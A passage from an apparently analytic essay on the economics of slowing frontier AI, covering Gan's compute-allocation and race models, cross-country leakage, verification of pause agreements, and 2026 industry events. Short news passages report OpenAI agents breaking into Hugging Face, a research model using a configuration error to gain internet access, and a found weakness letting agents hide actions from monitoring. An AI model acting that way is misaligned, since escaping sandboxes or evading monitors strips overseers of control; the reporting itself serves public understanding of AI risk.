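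Letting the regulator cut capability research as well barely reduces the risk further at this budget. If customers can use the freed chips, the best plan is practically the same. If they can't, the risk falls by another 0.9 percentage points, to 50.1%.

The results depend heavily on the assumed productivity of safety research. If a 12-month pause would lower the risk only to 50%, the best plan leaves a risk of 58.1% instead of 51.0%. If the pause would lower the risk to 30%, the best plan leaves 43.2%. The starting risk matters less for the choice between sources. The best plan leaves 13.8% if the starting risk is 25% and 5.3% if it is 10%, but the break-even stays at 63.5% because all the risks shrink in proportion.

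The cost per point of risk reduction in Gan's scenario and in Jones's baseline depends mostly on how well each author assumed safety spending works. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.56 billion. For three companies of that size, 11.5% of 18 months' revenue is roughly $24 billion, so a plan that lowers the risk by 24 points would cost around $1 billion per point. The true cost in Gan's scenario could be many times higher, because services can be worth far more to customers than they pay and revenue would surely grow. It would still be tiny compared with the $87 trillion per point in Jones's baseline.

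### Why larger programmes slow capability research

The more compute customers have already given up, the more they lose with each additional chip. Losing another percentage point hurts them nearly three times as much when their share has fallen to 4.3% as it did at 35.2%. The loss from taking a point from capability research doesn't grow in the same way.

The break-even therefore rises with the size of the programme. It reaches 95%, the most that customers could receive after the finish, when the budget is 30.2% of their services and they have 22% of compute left. Beyond that, taking the next point from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip.

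The next table shows the remaining risk at three budgets, with up to eleven changes in share. In the last two columns, capability research can be cut.

| Services customers may lose | Only customers pay | Research may pay too, customers can use the freed chips | Research may pay too, customers can't use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

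At the largest budget, sparing capability research from cuts leaves about 9 points more risk in one case and 15 in the other. Even the longest delays in the last two columns are only 2.8 and 5.1 months. The cuts come mainly at the start, when they delay every later level of capability and so give safety researchers more time before each one. The company also spends the extra months with weaker models, whose state risk is low.

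### What changes the answer

The break-even depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. In the cases below, capability research should give up compute if the figure is above 95%, no matter how many of the freed chips customers can use. If the figure is below 45%, customers should give up compute even if they can't use the freed chips.

| Assumption | Break-even |
|---|---|
| Main case | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
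| Research pace rises in full proportion to compute | 41.1% |
| Extra services lose value faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 239.9% |
| Extra services lose value more slowly (power of 0.75) | 42.9% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no compute of its own | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |

A company that devotes most of its compute to capability research loses little time from a small cut to that research. At the 11.5% budget, safety compute should always come from capability research if capability research's share is above 64%, and always from serving customers if that share is below 42%. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should get extra safety compute by slowing capability work.

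That conclusion is less certain than it looks. Excluding free users lowers the 73% to 66%, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. About 6% of that 66% goes to safety research, and removing it leaves 62%, just below the 64% at which the answer changes. The 62% still includes office work by staff. All these figures are minimums, so the true share could be above or below 64%. Gan accepts that it could be lower. The share also differs between companies and changes quickly. At OpenAI, research and development took about three-quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

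How quickly extra services lose value to customers matters even more. If they lose value quickly, customers care much more about the chips they still have than about the many more they would get at the finish. Delaying the finish then does them little harm, so the compute should come from capability research. Gan cites estimates that a 10% cut in the price of language models raises their use by only slightly more than 10% in the short run. If prices reflect what the last unit of use is worth to customers, these estimates imply that extra services lose value very fast. But people may use much more once they have had time to adapt to lower prices, which would favour taking the compute from customers.

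If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, taking a point of compute from capability research lowers risk by less than taking it from customers. This is because a delay helps in the model only through what safety researchers learn during it, while state risk builds up the whole time. If safety research as a whole works well but gains little from extra compute, the case for slowing capability research gets stronger, because extra time is still valuable while extra chips add little.

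People who disagree about whether alignment research needs chips or time should therefore also disagree about who should give up compute. Running the model can't settle their dispute, because they disagree about its inputs.

### Safety work that also advances capabilities

Taking chips from capability research slows it less if safety researchers make discoveries that improve the company's models. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work, which is why it wants companies to publish their safety research. But a company that had to publish all its code would keep its newest algorithms out of its safety experiments, so researchers might learn little about its real products. The project would let auditors approve exceptions, such as code that would reveal how a model is built, as long as the company publishes any progress on capabilities. It would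 also start with a safety share of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability work, and raise it towards 25% if the research seemed to be improving safety. The alternative it takes most seriously is to let auditors estimate how much a company would gain from using its safety results to improve its models, and adjust the required share accordingly.

To estimate the effect of its minimum shares, the project assumes that the 25% of compute used for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on capability research. Nobody has measured this five-to-one ratio, but Gan uses it too. Under his formula, cutting capability research to 5% of compute delays the finish by about 15 months, longer than the year China is supposed to need. Including the capability gains from safety research shortens the delay by a third, to about 10 months,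 even if every company follows the rule exactly.

He then asks what happens if a regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. He tries 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, whether early results still apply to later models, and whether safety work improves capabilities, among other things. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't improve capabilities, the best fixed rule leaves at most 0.28 points more risk than the best constant shares chosen with full knowledge.

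When safety work improves capabilities, a rule with the 11.5% budget can leave as much as 5.9 points more risk than necessary. The frontier moves faster than the regulator expected, so customers get better models sooner and lose fewer services than the budget allows. A regulator who had known this would have moved more compute to safety. If customers can use the freed chips, knowing in advance whether safety work improves capabilities would remove all of the excess risk, but knowing whether safety research is weak wouldn't reduce it.

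This result counts faster progress partly as a benefit to customers, and it covers only one company. Published safety work that improves capabilities would also help every other developer, including those in China that US rules don't reach. That could shorten the time the US has for a slowdown, and the model leaves out this effect.

### Promising both a risk limit and a deadline

A plan that leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe would satisfy very few people. In the second paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what it would take to keep the hazard low throughout. He considers a regulator who promises that the hazard will never exceed 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each, and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late.

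Keeping both promises requires safety research to reach a minimum productivity. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so knowledge has to halve it nearly six times. With every chip in safety research, learning is 2.74 times as fast as at full speed. The shortest time that could possibly be enough is:

ln(57) ÷ (0.086 × 2.74) ≈ 17.2 months

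The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30), the company cannot keep both promises under any policy. At half the assumed productivity, slowing down just enough to stay within the ceiling would make it 25 months late, and at a quarter, 52 months late.

The true minimum is higher, because a company that puts every chip into safety never develops anything. Gan proposes that the company first spend 12 months using all its compute for safety research, then follow its original 18-month development path. Its total compute quadruples in those 12 months, so the path then takes an eighth of its chips instead of half, leaving seven-eighths for safety. This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. If it is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive, Gan doesn't know whether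 any policy works.

At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario, and customers lose 13% of their services over five years. At the full assumed productivity, the risk is 2%.

Learning first would leave customers with nothing for 30 months. The loss over five years is only 13% because compute keeps doubling and the models get much better, so most of the five years' services come near the end. Measured over two years, the loss is 100%. On the five-year scale, the 11.5% budget from the first paper is a loss of less than 0.4%, so the loss from learning first is about 35 times as large. The company would also have no paying customers for those 30 months, and somebody else would have to cover its chips, salaries and debts. The model doesn't include money, so it doesn't show who would.

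A version that loses less service is possible if the regulator is confident that safety research is as productive as assumed. The company learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. This reduces services by 4.1% over five years, though still by about half over two years, and leaves an 8% risk. With better evidence that safety research works, promising a strict limit would therefore require a much smaller loss of services.

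The advice to learn first seems to contradict the AI Futures Project, which wants most of the extra time to come late, when AI can help with alignment. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that moves capability researchers' compute to safety. If safety research is equally productive throughout, the best time to pause is at the start, and the risk falls from 75% to 15%. The start is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Pausing late is clearly better only if early knowledge also loses half its value by the time the final models arrive. The best time to start is then after about nine months, but this lowers the risk only to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at the start. Both assumptions are plausible if today's methods won't work on much stronger models.

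Slowing down can increase the danger if safety research produces nothing useful. Gan tests minimum shares that leave 7.7% of compute for capability research, which uses up the full year of delay. In that case, the extra state risk raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule about older models, adjusted to cause the same delay, raises it by 16.8 points because most of its delay comes late, when state risk is highest. If the company takes the chips only from customers, the risk stays the same and customers lose the services.

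One exception is a 12-month pause at the start, which lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. Compute grows during the pause, so the company afterwards spends less time at each dangerous level. This result assumes that advancing faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. The AI Futures Project fears that it would, and warns that chips left unused during an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

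## Who would pay for a slowdown, and could rivals undo it?

Taxpayers and donors pay for alignment research. A $10 billion government programme would cost each American about $29 a year, while donors choose how much to give. A slowdown would cost some groups far more. Investors in AI companies would wait longer for profits, which might also be smaller, customers would keep using weaker models, and suppliers would lose orders. NDTV quotes an estimate that Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, will take in about $410 billion this fiscal year, up from about $27 billion four years ago.

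Some people would gain from a slowdown, including workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs to a better model. The companies with the best models might gain too, if the slowdown kept rivals from catching up.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Dario Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* lists the essay's three proposed steps. First, AI companies would let independent safety reviewers work inside them, which is the only step a company can take alone. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards, and eventually there would be global agreements. The plan also includes strict limits on AI chip exports.

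Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also called xAI), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all say they support slowing down. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* notes that they disagree on how to do it.

President Trump and China's government both rejected the proposal. Trump wrote that only China was happy about it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Chinese state media called the proposal a response to Chinese competition.

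The two complaints apply to different parts of the plan. If US companies slowed down and nothing else changed, Chinese companies would narrow the American lead. Chip export limits would slow Chinese companies too, and could widen that lead.

Amodei accepts that a global agreement needs China. He says it must be either verifiable beyond doubt or limited enough that cheating would not be "militarily existential". Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, would go further and have the United States and China negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can be sure that people will stay in control.

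### Who gains from a freeze?

Smaller AI companies say a freeze would protect the leaders. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks companies locked out by a freeze might have to close or sell themselves to a leader.

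These companies have an interest in opposing a freeze, but they could still be right, depending on what the rule stops. If every company has to stop where it is, the six-month gap becomes permanent. If the rule only prevents companies from going beyond today's best models, Bellamy's institute can catch up while the leaders wait. Most proposals concern the frontier, so they are closer to the second kind, although the cost of audits would still burden a small company more than a large one.

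On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. As evidence, they cite the public replies to Amodei's essay and the July statement in which AI company employees described intense competitive pressure against slowing alone.

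When the news appeared on 19 September, the companies had not responded, and the plaintiffs had only proposed to represent other subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, and public statements of support may not be enough.

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least enable them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. A law that limited every company would probably avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of an agreement with its rivals.

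The government has not proposed such a law. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal safety controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

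OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in 2026, which gives a little evidence about what a pause costs the company that pauses.

In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It described the pause as part of a temporary slowdown in scaling. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Smaller runs and work on customer products continued.

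OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted on 1 October. It announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reported several more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

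Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Neither company seems to have published a figure for the cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it "incurred great cost" in August. The article also gives an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million, but this is for the compute OpenAI used to investigate the attack.

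If research still takes about half of OpenAI's expected $50 billion compute bill, idling every research chip would have wasted about $1 billion during the two-week pause and about $0.75 billion during the 11-day pause. These are rough upper limits, and the true figures must be lower, at least for August, because much of the research continued.

Any effect of the pauses on OpenAI's value is hard to see. On 29 September, during the second pause, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI did give up on going public this year, and Altman said the company was focusing on safety. Press reports in late September said it had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but the reason was the model's behaviour in safety tests.

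Talk of a slowdown may have hurt suppliers more. NDTV says it helped end a tentative recovery in an index of chipmakers' shares. The index was then 19% below its June peak, but rising interest rates and doubts about the returns on AI were also pushing prices down, so the slowdown debate can have caused only part of that fall.

None of this measures the cost of delaying the whole frontier, because rivals kept working. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause.

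### Why one company's restraint achieves little

In his paper on prizes, Gan models how fast three competing companies would choose to develop AI. He assumes the same 18-month rise in AI capability and the same 75% risk as in his work on compute. Each company decides how much compute to put into capability research. Going faster raises the risk for everyone but improves that company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

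A company accepts one more month of delay only if:

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

V is how much another month of delay lowers the total hazard. N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, another month is worthwhile to a racing company only if V is at least about 8.3%. If one rule binds all the companies, none can get ahead, and V needs to be only at least r, or 0.25%. The threshold is higher for a racing company because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, and because delay improves its rivals' odds of winning the prize.

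| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Length | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One nearly stops, two race | 35% at the two | Not given | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

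If one company nearly stops, the risk falls 27% as much as it would under the unlimited common rule, and that company gives up most of its chance at the prize.

The model isn't evidence that companies really race this hard, because Gan chose κ so that three racing companies would put half their compute into research. The nearly complete stop under the common rule is also exaggerated, because companies in the model earn nothing from customers along the way. The finding that one company's restraint does much less than a common rule depends less on these choices.

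The last two rows are relevant to the smaller firms' complaint. If a slowdown left two strong companies instead of four, customers would have less choice, but each company would have less reason to hurry. Gan cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who find that splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a larger danger doesn't make rivals more careful once a race has begun. Suppose the country that launches AI first wins a prize worth 20, but the launch carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100. A country that launches expects 20 − 10 = 10. A country that waits while its rival launches expects 0 − 10 = −10. Launching is better by 20, and would still be better by 20 if each country stood to lose 1,000, because a country faces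 the same danger whether it launches or its rival does.

This reasoning fails if waiting makes the rival less likely to launch, or if one side's AI would be safer than the other's. Other models allow more restraint. Gan summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. They also find that a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. That model describes the choice before a race starts.

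Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. The attack on Hugging Face is a partial counterexample, since it led OpenAI to pause, but training resumed within weeks.

Gan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and making the winner share the prize. Damages are hard to collect after a catastrophe, so liability would have to deter companies beforehand. Sharing the prize looks more promising in his model, where cutting the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. It would also cost society little, because shared winnings are a transfer between companies, paid for by the winner's shareholders.

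### When one country slows alone

If one country slows down while others keep going, that country bears the full cost of its slowdown, but the world gets less delay than if they all slowed down. Economists call a similar problem in climate policy "leakage", where a rule in one country moves pollution to another.

Suppose US companies would build a dangerous kind of AI in 18 months and Chinese companies would build it six months later. If only the US stops for two years, Chinese companies still build it in month 24, and US companies build it in month 42. The US pause therefore delays the world's first such AI by only six months. Under the substantial forecast from Korinek and colleagues, a two-year delay costs the US $4.3 trillion. That is about $0.7 trillion per month of global delay, compared with $0.2 trillion if China stopped too. The loss would be smaller if US firms could use Chinese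 models from month 24.

The example assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on the US. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes instead that the follower gets much of its progress by learning from the leader:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. If the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to draw level, about 80% of its progress must have come from copying. The 12 months is the AI Futures Project's guess, so the 80% is a guess as well. A follower that kept up through its own research alone would draw level in six months, and one with as much research capacity as the leader in 4.4.

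In Gan's main case, rivals undo little of the benefit when the leader pauses alone. If both countries race, the risk of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, and a joint pause lowers it to 27%. But Gan assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by some defensive action. Without that assumption, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79% rather than 7%.

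A one-year pause delays AI by less than a year because compute keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's equations, a 12-month pause at the start moves the finish from month 18 to about month 23.

Some slowdown rules can increase the total danger when a rival is racing. A cap on monthly risk lowers the probability of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the combined probability from 80% to 97%. Letting only older models help with research raises the combined probability to 87%. Most of the delay from both rules comes late, when the rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Allocating 5% of compute to research and 25% to safety spreads the delay more evenly, and the combined probability falls to 41%. So the cap, which the AI Futures Project prefers, could be a poor choice for a country acting alone.

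### Spending a lead on safety

A leader that can't make others stop could still use its lead time for safety work. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, calls this a surgical pause. The leader keeps developing AI until just before it becomes dangerous, then stops for slightly less time than its rival needs to catch up. The extra time comes late, as the AI Futures Project wants, and the leader still finishes first. In principle, one company could do this without anyone else's agreement.

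It is hard for a company to know when to pause and how long its lead is. If it pauses too early, it uses up its lead before the extra time would be most useful, and if it overestimates its lead, rivals overtake it. The companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to pause, so a badly timed pause could leave the frontier to companies that care less about it.

In Gan's model, a leader that slows below its follower's pace also loses some of its lead, which leaves less time for a later pause even if the follower never overtakes. The leader can lose first place if it puts less than about 0.85% of its compute into capability research, but the common rule would choose only 0.06% if there were no foreign rival.

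A longer lead would leave more time for a slowdown. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic claims that tighter export controls and measures against copying American models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It adds that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Gan finds that halving the rate of copying would add 2.9 months to the follower's 12-month catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add 1.3 months. Protecting research results might therefore gain more time than restricting chips, though Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost.

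The strongest reason against relying on a lead is that someone must first race to gain it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would probably reduce the time left for alignment, draw money away from safety research and make it much harder for the US and China to cooperate on it. A government that had just won might also prefer to use its lead against its rival. The case is different for a lead that already exists, because choosing not to use it for safety wouldn't recover the time lost in gaining it.

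### What it takes to check an agreement

A joint pause avoids leakage if each country can detect cheating in time to respond. Gan asks how much monitoring would deter a country from secretly restarting, and how much both countries would be willing to pay for.

If inspections detect a secret programme at a rate of m per month, and the other country has w months to respond, the chance of detection in time is 1 − e^(−mw). With Gan's illustrative values for cooperating, racing and cheating successfully, a country does better by complying than by cheating if m is at least 0.383 ÷ w. At the start w is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032, which gives a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. Both countries would pay for inspections with a detection rate of up to 0.056 per month, so they would support the agreement as long as the response time is at least 6.9 months.

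The catch-up time keeps shrinking because a country that cheats later has more chips to cheat with. It falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months, short of the five years that Plan A's pause is supposed to last. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost 32 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never begins.

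Rivals that are closer together have less time to respond. If the follower has as much research capacity as the leader, its 4.4-month catch-up time is too short from the start. Committing both countries to the same amount of safety research would extend the main example to about 25 months, because it would make cooperation safer and so more valuable.

A 32% chance of detection may be enough to make cheating a bad bet, but a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. Keeping that chance below 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start (2.3 ÷ 12, or 0.19 a month), more than three times what either country in the example would pay for. The amount they would pay for is hard to reconcile with Amodei's demand for ironclad verification.

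Gan measures monitoring costs in units of national benefit, which we can't convert into dollars. For a rough comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency spends very roughly $200 million a year checking nuclear material in more than 180 countries. Even if inspecting AI data centres cost ten times as much, that would be minor next to a delay that costs trillions.

Secrecy may be the greater obstacle. Inspectors who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a frontier model may also learn about military work or trade secrets, and Gan's game leaves out this risk. Better inspection methods would help, and governments could start developing them before agreeing on any pause. IFP recommends using the US government's AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

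### Funding that rivals can use

One government can start funding alignment research without waiting for others. If it publishes the results, foreign companies can use them too, which benefits everyone if a misaligned AI from any country could cause a catastrophe. In Gan's model, the follower country learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If both countries paused for a year and the follower matched the leader's safety research, the global risk would be about 21% instead of 27%, a relative reduction of 22%.

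Each country also has less reason to pay for its own research when it can use other people's. A government may hope that others will fund the work, although the sums are small enough that a large country could pay for much of it alone.

Published alignment research can also speed up rivals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as alignment research and later helped turn language models into popular products. In Gan's simple model of a follower that needs 12 months to catch up, 10% faster copying would shorten the leader's lead by a little over half a month. A funder could reduce this loss by withholding results that mainly improve capabilities, but someone would have to decide which results do.

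Safer AI may also encourage companies to go faster. Suppose safety research became 25% more productive. If companies kept their speed, the risk in Gan's three-company race would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by raising the research share of their compute from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the safety gain is lost. Funding still helps in this example, and part of its benefit comes from helping foreign competitors, so leakage undermines funding much less than it undermines a pause by one country.

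### Which cost would a government accept?

The forum calculation uses a guess that spending $1 of public money is about as hard politically as giving up $10 to $100 of future economic value through regulation. A simpler version compares $1 of spending with $10 of company value.

A $5 trillion delay would be as hard to pass as $500 billion of spending at a ratio of 10, or $50 billion at a ratio of 100. Under the forum formula with current budgets, matching a ten-year delay takes about $210 billion of extra research spending over ten years. The two policies would then be equally hard to pass at a ratio of about 24, with the delay harder at lower ratios and easier at higher ones. The guess is too vague to show which policy would be easier to pass.

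Some evidence suggests that governments impose costs they would never pay themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying with the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would cost about $65 billion in 2020, roughly seven times the agency's own budget that year. But voters could see and breathe the cleaner air, and the benefits of a slowdown would be much harder to notice. Nobody asked Congress to spend the $65 billion directly, so the example shows only that a large indirect cost can be acceptable.

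A slowdown would probably be harder to pass than its low public cost implies, because a few companies and their shareholders would lose a great deal and so have a strong reason to organise against it. Taxpayers, by contrast, would hardly notice the cost of a research programme. Company value can therefore matter a lot politically, even though it is a poor measure of what society loses. In the 2026 dispute, however, several of the companies that would lose revenue asked for a slower pace, and the president refused.

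The US government has so far done very little to slow frontier AI or pay for alignment research. It has approved small research grants but no binding limit on the speed of development. Because a limit would have been a far larger step, we can't tell from this record how hard each option was to get per dollar.
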